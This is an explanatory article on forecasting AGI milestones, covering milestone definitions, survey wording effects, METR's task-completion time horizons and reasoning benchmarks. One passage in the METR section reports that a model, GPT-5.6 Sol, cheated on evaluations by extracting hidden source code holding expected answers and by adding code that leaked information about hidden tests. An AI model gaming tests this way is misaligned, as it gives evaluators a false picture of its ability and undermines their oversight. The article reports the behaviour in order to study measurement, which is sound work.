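# Forecasting Milestones Toward AGI, 2025–2035: Agents, Reasoning Benchmarks and Self-Improving AI

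## What AGI forecasts predict and how to read them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Researchers, AI companies, survey teams and prediction markets forecast when it will arrive and when AI will reach narrower milestones, such as doing all of an AI company's programming. The dates range from 2027 to the next century. Part of that range reflects real disagreement about how fast AI is improving. Much of the rest arises because forecasters use the same term for different events or report different points on a probability curve.

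Nearly all current forecasts concern systems built around a language model. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further by rewarding good answers and finished tasks. An agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to results. For example, a coding agent reads a bug report, edits the files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop.

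A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models with each other and over time. It becomes saturated when strong models solve nearly all of its tasks, so their scores no longer separate them. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND.

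### A date is one point on a curve

A complete forecast gives the probability, F(t), that the milestone will have arrived by each date t. The median is the date at which F reaches 50 percent. The 10th percentile is the date at which F reaches 10 percent, so the forecaster sees a one-in-ten chance that the milestone arrives earlier. At the 90th percentile, there is a one-in-ten chance that it arrives later or never. The mode, or most likely year, is the year in which F rises the most.

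The percentiles of a forecast can lie far apart. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates AI progress and was published with its builders' own forecasts. One builder, Eli Lifland, put the 10th percentile for full automation of coding at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. His forecast therefore places 40 percent of the probability in the five years before the median, about 8 percentage points a year, and another 40 percent in the more than fifty years between the median and the 90th percentile, less than one point a year.

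Statisticians call this shape a long right tail. It is natural for technology forecasts because the milestone cannot arrive earlier than today, while an unforeseen obstacle could delay it for decades. The tail also explains why the most likely year usually comes before the median. The probability for each year peaks early, but the running total reaches one half only after some of the less likely years that follow are added.

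*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. That was the team's most likely year, but their medians were later. When the team published new forecasts, several newspapers in January 2026 compared the old most likely year with a new median or model output and reported the difference as a delay. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* compares medians instead, and shows that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030. Counting from 2027 overstates that delay by a year. The post also distinguishes the median forecast from the date a model produces when every parameter is set to its median value, which readers easily mistake for a median. That date can differ significantly from the median of many simulations with varying parameters.

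Survey medians need some care too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent for each milestone, fitted a smooth curve to each set of three, and averaged the curves. The survey's "median" is the date at which the averaged curve crosses 50 percent, which may be a date no respondent named. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

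Companies sometimes give a date but leave the probability vague, which makes the forecast hard to score afterwards. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that some of Anthropic's statements ("we expect") suggest a probability above 50 percent, while others sound weaker.

### The milestones in order

The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term AGI with a sequence of narrower milestones, and much of the recent debate uses the project's terms.

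The least demanding milestone is the Automated Coder (AC). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AC may still be a mediocre scientist, because research also takes what forecasters call research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

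The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has both skills. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts this milestone roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, not only AI research. In the AI Futures Project's thought experiment, a TED-AI placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare could fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the US.

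Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the highest level. It exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model measures these gaps in standard deviations, a unit of how widely a population is spread around its average. If the best human is 3 standard deviations above the median, ASI is at 3 + 2 × 3 = 9. No human population is large enough to include anyone at that level, so the threshold is stipulated and can't be checked by comparison with people.

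Forecasters expect roughly this order because a SAR could do the research that leads to the later milestones. The time the later steps take has to be estimated separately from the AC's arrival date, and the model's builders call their conversion of AI research skill into general ability very rough.

Other forecasters use broader targets. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can perform "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, which is close to the wording in OpenAI's charter. This leaves open which work counts and how much is "most". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives its expert panel a much more exact target, which includes a price limit and requires the system to be commercially available. Grace and colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and "full automation of labour".

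| Milestone | Range of work | Human standard | Cost or availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | Coding at an AI company | The company's whole coding staff, without AI | Runs on 5% of the company's compute |
| SAR | AI research, including coding | A team of the world's best researchers, without AI | Research taste on 1% of compute, coding on 5% |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top experts | Can do any tenth of US remote jobs on half of US AI compute |
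| ASI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Twice the gap between the best human and the median professional | No separate limit stated |
| HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| AGI (Sarma and colleagues) | Most economically valuable work | Human level | None |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |

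Even the same label can mean different things in different surveys. In an older survey tradition, which Sarma and colleagues also describe, HLMI means AI that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human. That standard is much easier to meet than doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

### How wording moves the answer

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the 50 percent date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. HLMI requires unaided machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour requires the same for every occupation. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, so the two dates should be close.

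Part of this gap may have causes other than the words "task" and "occupation". Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupations question followed several concrete cases, including truck drivers and surgeons, and picturing a robot surgeon may make respondents more cautious. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people answered about adoption despite the instruction to ignore it. Sarma and colleagues make the same substitution when they describe the 2116 figure as requiring economic deployment.

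The same survey allows a cleaner comparison, because Grace and colleagues randomly split respondents between two question formats. Half got fixed probabilities and supplied years ("when will the chance be 50 percent?"). The other half got fixed years and supplied probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). The 50 percent point for HLMI was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years. The milestone was the same, so the difference came from the question format. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, and a 17-year gap between them means the forecasts are too imprecise to distinguish one year from the next.

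### Capability, deployment and deliberate delay

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between capability, deployment and societal transformation. A system can exist in a laboratory well before anyone outside can use it, and people can use it for years before it shows up in productivity or employment figures. Computer scientists tend to forecast capability and economists tend to forecast transformation, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major labour impact until 2045" can both be right. In US manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so the history of electricity is a reason to expect a delay but a poor guide to its length.

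Most of the milestones above concern capability. The ladder from AC to ASI does so by design, since its tests are defined as if the system were dropped into the present day. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone also depends partly on deployment, because it requires a product on sale, and it counts as reached only when more than half of the institute's panel agrees that AGI exists. Both requirements push the institute's dates later than those of a pure capability forecast.

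People can also disagree about AI's economic effects because they disagree about its capabilities. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and Anthropic staff for *The AI expectations gap*. They found that 39 percent of the adults and 91 percent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. People who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. The two groups seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how its capabilities would affect jobs.

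Some forecasters predict when events other than AGI will happen. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists several, including the "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These predictions are easily mixed in with AGI forecasts. For example, the AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's AGI medians includes a 2020 remark about the point of no return and a 2023 estimate for automating 99 percent of fully remote jobs.

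Some forecasts are also conditional. When Lifland and colleagues forecast in November 2026 that a SAR would likely arrive in 2027, they added "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Forecasters often leave such a slowdown out of the technical estimate because trends in compute and test scores carry little information about whether governments or companies will choose to hold back. Another reason for the condition here is that Lifland and colleagues call for a pause, and an unconditional forecast would have to guess how far readers will act on the warning.

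To get an overall probability from a forecast that assumes no slowdown, a reader has to include the chance that people choose to slow down. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60 percent chance by a certain date without a slowdown and 10 percent with one, and the reader thinks a slowdown has a 30 percent chance. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45 percent. The milestone goes from likely to slightly less likely than not, although nobody's view of the technology has changed.

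Conditions of another sort hide in survey medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, names 2050 as the median year. Including the futures in which it does not arrive by then, the even-odds date is where the conditional curve reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 percent. That falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065, the panel's 75 percent point. (This is rough, because it combines medians of separate answers.)

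### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast spreads probability over many futures, whereas a scenario describes one of them in detail. The details make a scenario vivid but improbable. Ten independent details that are each 70 percent likely have less than a 3 percent chance of all coming true. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team chose what it thought most likely on the large questions, then had to fill in specifics it considered individually unlikely, such as the exact goals an AI would acquire. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the co-author Scott Alexander, calls the result an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that it is faster than about four in five of the futures he had in mind.

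A wrong detail is therefore only weak evidence against a scenario, and a correct one is only weak evidence for its date. It is more useful to check whether the main causal steps happen in the order and at the speed described. Some scenario writers make no claim about likelihood. CFG, a European think tank, wanted its AI scenarios to cover a range of futures, so it began by listing 25 parameters that could shape the technology's course, much as the UN's climate panel and the oil company Shell begin theirs. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI forecasts in a similar way, much as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

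### What goes into a published date

Most published timelines combine four ingredients, in very different proportions.

Forecasters estimate the starting speed of progress by extrapolating a trend, commonly in the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability. If the horizon is H₀ today, doubles every d months and must reach H* for the milestone, the wait is d × log₂(H*/H₀) months. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or 40 months at a doubling time of four months and 70 months at seven. The forecaster has to choose H*, and Lifland and colleagues concede that it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

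Forecasters model inputs to judge whether the trend can last. AI progress has depended on growing supplies of computing power, researchers and data, and limits on chips, energy or investment could slow it. Some older forecasts relied almost entirely on inputs. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, projected when developers could afford it, and gave a median forecast of 2050.

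Feedback models add the effect of AI on AI research. Better systems speed up the search for still better ones, while the remaining ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates sharply after the first research milestones if the speedup is the stronger effect, and otherwise levels off until more computing power arrives. Much of the disagreement about what happens after the AC is about which effect is stronger, and there is little direct evidence on this.

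Forecasters use expert judgement to fill the many gaps in their data. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its model's parameters rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Forecasters also use judgement to adjust a model's results. For example, Lifland's simulation gave late 2030 for automated coding. Lifland then added about a year and a half to reach the mid-2032 median quoted earlier, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and for training data shortages, which the model omits.

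## How long a task AI agents can finish

The time horizons that AI forecasters extrapolate come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure, which gives a score in hours and so is easier to relate to real work than a percentage on a test. The AI Futures Project has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, an article that criticizes how people use the benchmark.

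A two-hour horizon means that the agent has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. Readers often mistake the horizon for the time an agent can work unattended, but when the agent succeeds, it is typically several times faster than the person.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically. Each has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one. A better example of a long task, from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems.

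METR then pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They earn extra for speed or success, and they fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run past eight hours, according to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two. This gives a very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. About four people typically attempt each task, but 29 percent of the tasks have no valid human times and use a value from an expert instead, according to a reanalysis by two statisticians, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

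METR's estimates of task length could be too high or too low. The people METR times are new to each task, and someone who already knew the code would be faster, so METR thinks it probably overestimates how long experts need. Leaving out failed attempts lowers the estimates, because slow people are more likely to give up or run out of time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took the failures into account and got horizons 28 to 47 percent longer.

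Next come the agents. METR connects a model to a scaffold, adjusts the set-up on a small separate set of tasks, and then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. If p is an agent's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, the curve is

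ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the agent's overall ability, and β sets how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 0.8 the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80 percent horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

As an invented example, suppose α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. The 50 percent horizon is then 2⁷ = 128 minutes, and the 80 percent horizon is about 26 minutes. The agent has an 86 percent chance of finishing a 15-minute task and a 24 percent chance of finishing an eight-hour task. The two horizons are close to METR's first results for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, which *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent.

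The 80 percent horizon is more useful than the 50 percent horizon for deciding what to delegate without close review, but it depends more on the choice of curve. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the logistic curve, which raises the 50 percent horizon and lowers the 80 percent one. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternative curves cut recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could skew the result.

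In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the gap between the two horizons. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the 80 percent horizon is always 32 percent of the 50 percent horizon. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes instead of 25. Later analyses suggested that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate in 2026. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the horizon data can't show whether the rate falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern even if the failure rate on each task is constant. Tasks of equal length do differ a lot in difficulty for AI. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes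 and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From seven months to about four

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 percent horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released that year, and about 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. They calculated that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years if the trend continued and carried over to real software work.

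In January 2026 METR released a revised version, *Time Horizon 1.1*, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time from 2019 onward remained 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months, although METR did not retest the models from before 2023. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 days on the new ones, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days.

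Some of that change came from the change in tasks rather than from AI progress. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, and this made the trend line steeper.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | METR's estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | January 2026 |
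| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | January 2026 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (cheating counted as failure) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | June 2026 |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so the January figures are no longer exact. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file as of October 2026, lists Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours.

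The growth rate is more reliable than any individual horizon, because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon without changing the growth rate. ErnestScribbler tried several ways of handling the uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in each, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate, however. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

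### Where the measurement runs out

Estimating a 50 percent horizon requires some tasks that are easy for the agent and some that are too hard, and METR began to run out of hard ones in early 2026. No task in the set takes longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the times for the other 26. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26, already describes the new set as nearly saturated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, and the top of the estimate's confidence interval is more than twelve times the bottom. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

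Cheating made the problem worse. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In another, it added code to its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

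METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a 50 percent horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and left several of the most informative long tasks without data. Counting them as failures is too harsh if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes rewards something other than the skill the tasks are meant to test. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-run trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

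On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements using much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The longer tasks extend the range of the measurement, but most of the human times in the new set are estimates. If the estimators overestimate these times more as tasks get longer, the doubling time will look too short.

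### Extending the line

A rough projection can start from a horizon of 16 hours in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, so the horizon would have to double almost seven times to reach it. That would take until August 2028 if it doubles every four months, or May 2030 if it doubles every seven. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an October paper on the software business, extends METR's trend to the same 2,000 hours. It leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours and describes its dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast that AI will replace software products.

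Small changes in the doubling time add up. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before (4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24). This growth is superexponential. Seven doublings take about 21 months, and infinitely many take only 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The horizon would then become infinite in August 2029, meaning the agent would have at least even odds of finishing a task of any length.

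| Doubling time | Months to 40 hours (a week) | Months to 167 hours (a month) | Months to 2,000 hours (a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months throughout | 9 | 24 | 49 |
| 4 months, then 10% longer each time | 5 | 15 | 38 |
| 4 months throughout | 5 | 14 | 28 |
| 4 months, then 10% shorter each time | 5 | 12 | 21 |

The three curves that start with a four-month doubling time reach a 40-hour horizon within about a week of each other, but they reach 2,000 hours up to 17 months apart. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon in November therefore fits all three, and is somewhat early for the seven-month curve. Only measurements on much longer tasks will distinguish the three.

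These dates are for 50 percent success. If the 80 percent horizon is a fifth as long as the 50 percent horizon, as it was for GPT-5, reaching the same task lengths at 80 percent success would take another 2.3 doublings, or about nine months at one doubling every four months.

### Will the doubling time keep shrinking?

The doubling time has shrunk so far. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimates that on METR's original tasks it was about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. But the record is so short that it is hard to tell a steady acceleration from a single increase in speed, and there is no sign of a further drop in the latest figure. That figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days METR measured in January for models since 2024, though on different tasks.

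Reinforcement learning is a good candidate to explain a one-time speedup. It trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and works best when a program can check the answer. AI companies began to spend heavily on it around 2024. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year afterwards. It expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of computing costs and can no longer grow so much faster than the total. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speedup on three measures of AI progress, mostly in programming and mathematics. This fits the explanation, because answers in both fields are easy to check.

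One argument for further acceleration is based on how agents fail. If an agent's failure rate is constant during a task, halving the rate doubles its horizon. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes gains more from the same halving. The analyses that led Ord to drop the constant rate used the success curve S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), in which κ = 1 means a constant failure rate and a lower κ means that the rate falls as the task goes on. Halving the failure rate at every point then multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/κ). The best models had a κ between 0.6 and 0.9, so their horizons would grow by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2. People had a κ of about 0.37, which gives a factor of 6.5. If agents became more like people in this respect, steady progress in reducing errors would produce shorter and shorter doubling times. This argument assumes that κ describes what happens within a task, but *Within-task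 hazards of AI agents* says the data cannot show that.

Another argument is about the end point. An agent that can match people on tasks of every length has no finite horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. So if such an agent ever arrives, growth must outpace an exponential at some stage. This is logically sound but doesn't help much with dates, because the acceleration could begin next year or after the horizon has passed a decade. (AI that speeds up AI research could also shorten the doubling time, if the effect is strong enough.)

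METR, however, found that an exponential fit the data much better than a hyperbolic curve, which shoots up to infinity at a fixed date. That comparison used models released up to March 2025, before most of the recent speedup. The superexponential curve published with *AI 2027* put the 80 percent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. In August of that year, a reply to tdo's post called GPT-5's 25-minute horizon strong evidence against the curve. The horizon did stay well below it. At the end of the year, Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of about five hours, which suggests roughly one hour at 80 percent. This counts against the *AI 2027* curve, but a gentler acceleration would still fit the data.

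It is also unclear whether equal steps on METR's scale are equal steps in ability. In August 2026 Gregory Lewis argued in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that this is not true of any existing measure of AI, so an upward bend in a curve may reflect the scale rather than the technology. In METR's data, for example, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models moved through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so part of the speedup in those years may be an artefact of the scale. This cannot explain the later rise from one hour to twelve within about a year.

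### From benchmark tasks to real work

The most common objection is that METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people, unwritten knowledge and goals that nobody can score automatically. METR agrees, and its first study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In the November round, METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its own researchers could use, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review. Claude Opus 5.5 nevertheless reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. In another test that month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from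 the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between METR's chart and real work, using internal data that OpenAI and Google had published. At 80 percent success, the horizon on employees' real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long for the same models.

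A constant gap would delay the dates by less than those ratios suggest, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. This is more serious, because a gap that keeps widening pushes the dates back further every year. But four months is a short period, and the level of an 80 percent horizon is very sensitive to impossible tasks. If a fifth of the tasks at every length are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80 percent of the time, and any ordinary mistake pushes it below the threshold. Naam discusses this problem in an addendum, but its size is hard to know because neither company's employees chose their tasks to form a test.

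A related objection is that METR measures little besides software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but differed widely in length. Horizons in science questions, maths contests and competitive programming ranged from about 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates, which puts them roughly two years behind at a four-month doubling time. The exception was self-driving, which grew more slowly, at 0.6 doublings a year. The study supports extending the trend beyond software, but it does little to answer the objection about messy work because the tests in these other fields also had clear answers.

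Even within software, a program that passes its tests may not be good enough to use. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, accepts a solution if the project's tests pass. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the solutions that had passed, because of poor code quality or breaches of the project's conventions. Test-based horizons therefore overstate how much finished work an agent delivers. The rejected work is not necessarily wasted, since maintainers also send back code from human contributors, who then revise it. For forecasts, the important measure is how much human time the corrections take, which a pass rate does not capture.

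The last difficulty is choosing the horizon that would amount to full automation. Forecasters need it to date the Automated Coder, but Lifland and colleagues concede that it is unclear. At a four-month doubling time, raising the requirement from one working month to ten working years moves the date from mid-2027 to late 2029. A low requirement makes sense if long projects are mostly chains of shorter tasks, and if agents can learn to divide up the work and check the pieces. A higher one makes sense if the hard part of a year-long project is remembering why earlier decisions were made and noticing when the goal itself should change. METR's tasks don't do much to test whether agents notice when a goal should change, because the goal is fixed in advance.

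## Reasoning benchmarks and combined capability scores

Reasoning benchmarks give models hard questions or puzzles, whereas METR tests whether an agent can carry out a piece of work. Forecasters have used reasoning benchmarks for longer and on many more models. Some forecasters extrapolate scores on a single benchmark, while others combine dozens of benchmarks into an index.

### Forecasting from one benchmark

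Benchmark scores usually follow an S-curve. They stay near zero while almost every task is too hard, climb quickly once models can solve typical tasks, and level off when only the hardest or faulty tasks remain. Forecasters can straighten this curve by converting each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The log-odds are −2.2 at 10 percent, zero at 50 percent and 2.2 at 90 percent.

Suppose the best score on a 100-question test rises from 10 percent in January to 30 percent in July. The log-odds rise from −2.20 to −0.85, a gain of 1.35 in six months. Reaching 90 percent requires a further gain of 3.04, which takes 13.5 months at the same pace, so the forecast is August of the following year. A straight line through the raw percentages would reach 90 percent in 18 months and pass 100 percent three months later.

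The method works badly near the floor and the ceiling. One extra correct answer adds 0.04 to the log-odds if it takes a model from 50 to 51 percent, but 0.70 if it takes the model from 1 to 2 percent. At the pace in the example, the first is about five days of progress and the second is three months. A score of zero has log-odds of minus infinity and can't be included in the fit. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, add that the floor and ceiling are often not at 0 and 100 percent. Guessing earns 25 percent on a multiple-choice test with four options, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100.

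### Three tests from release to late 2026

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024. It contained several hundred unpublished problems written by mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. The best models of the time solved less than 2 percent. Tier 4, a few dozen research-level problems, followed in 2025. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 97.6 percent on the second version of Tier 4 and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8 percent. Epoch AI had presented FrontierMath as a way to track progress towards expert-level mathematics, not as a test for AGI.

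Humanity's Last Exam has stayed difficult for longer. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published it in January 2025, with about 2,500 short-answer and multiple-choice questions from over a hundred subjects. Leading models scored below 10 percent at the time. Its makers wrote that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not by itself suggest AGI or the ability to do research independently. In OpenAI's launch table, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0 percent with tools and GPT-6 Astra 57.2 percent. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a version called HLE-Diamond.

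The slower rise may partly reflect errors in the exam's answer key, which limit the highest achievable score. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that 29 percent of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published evidence. If a fifth of all the exam's answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 80 percent, and a score of 65 percent would be about four-fifths of that maximum.

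ARC-AGI, first published by the AI researcher François Chollet in 2019, tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same rule to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that the best language models went from 0 percent in 2020 to 5 percent in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. Extrapolating from the earlier scores would not have predicted this jump.

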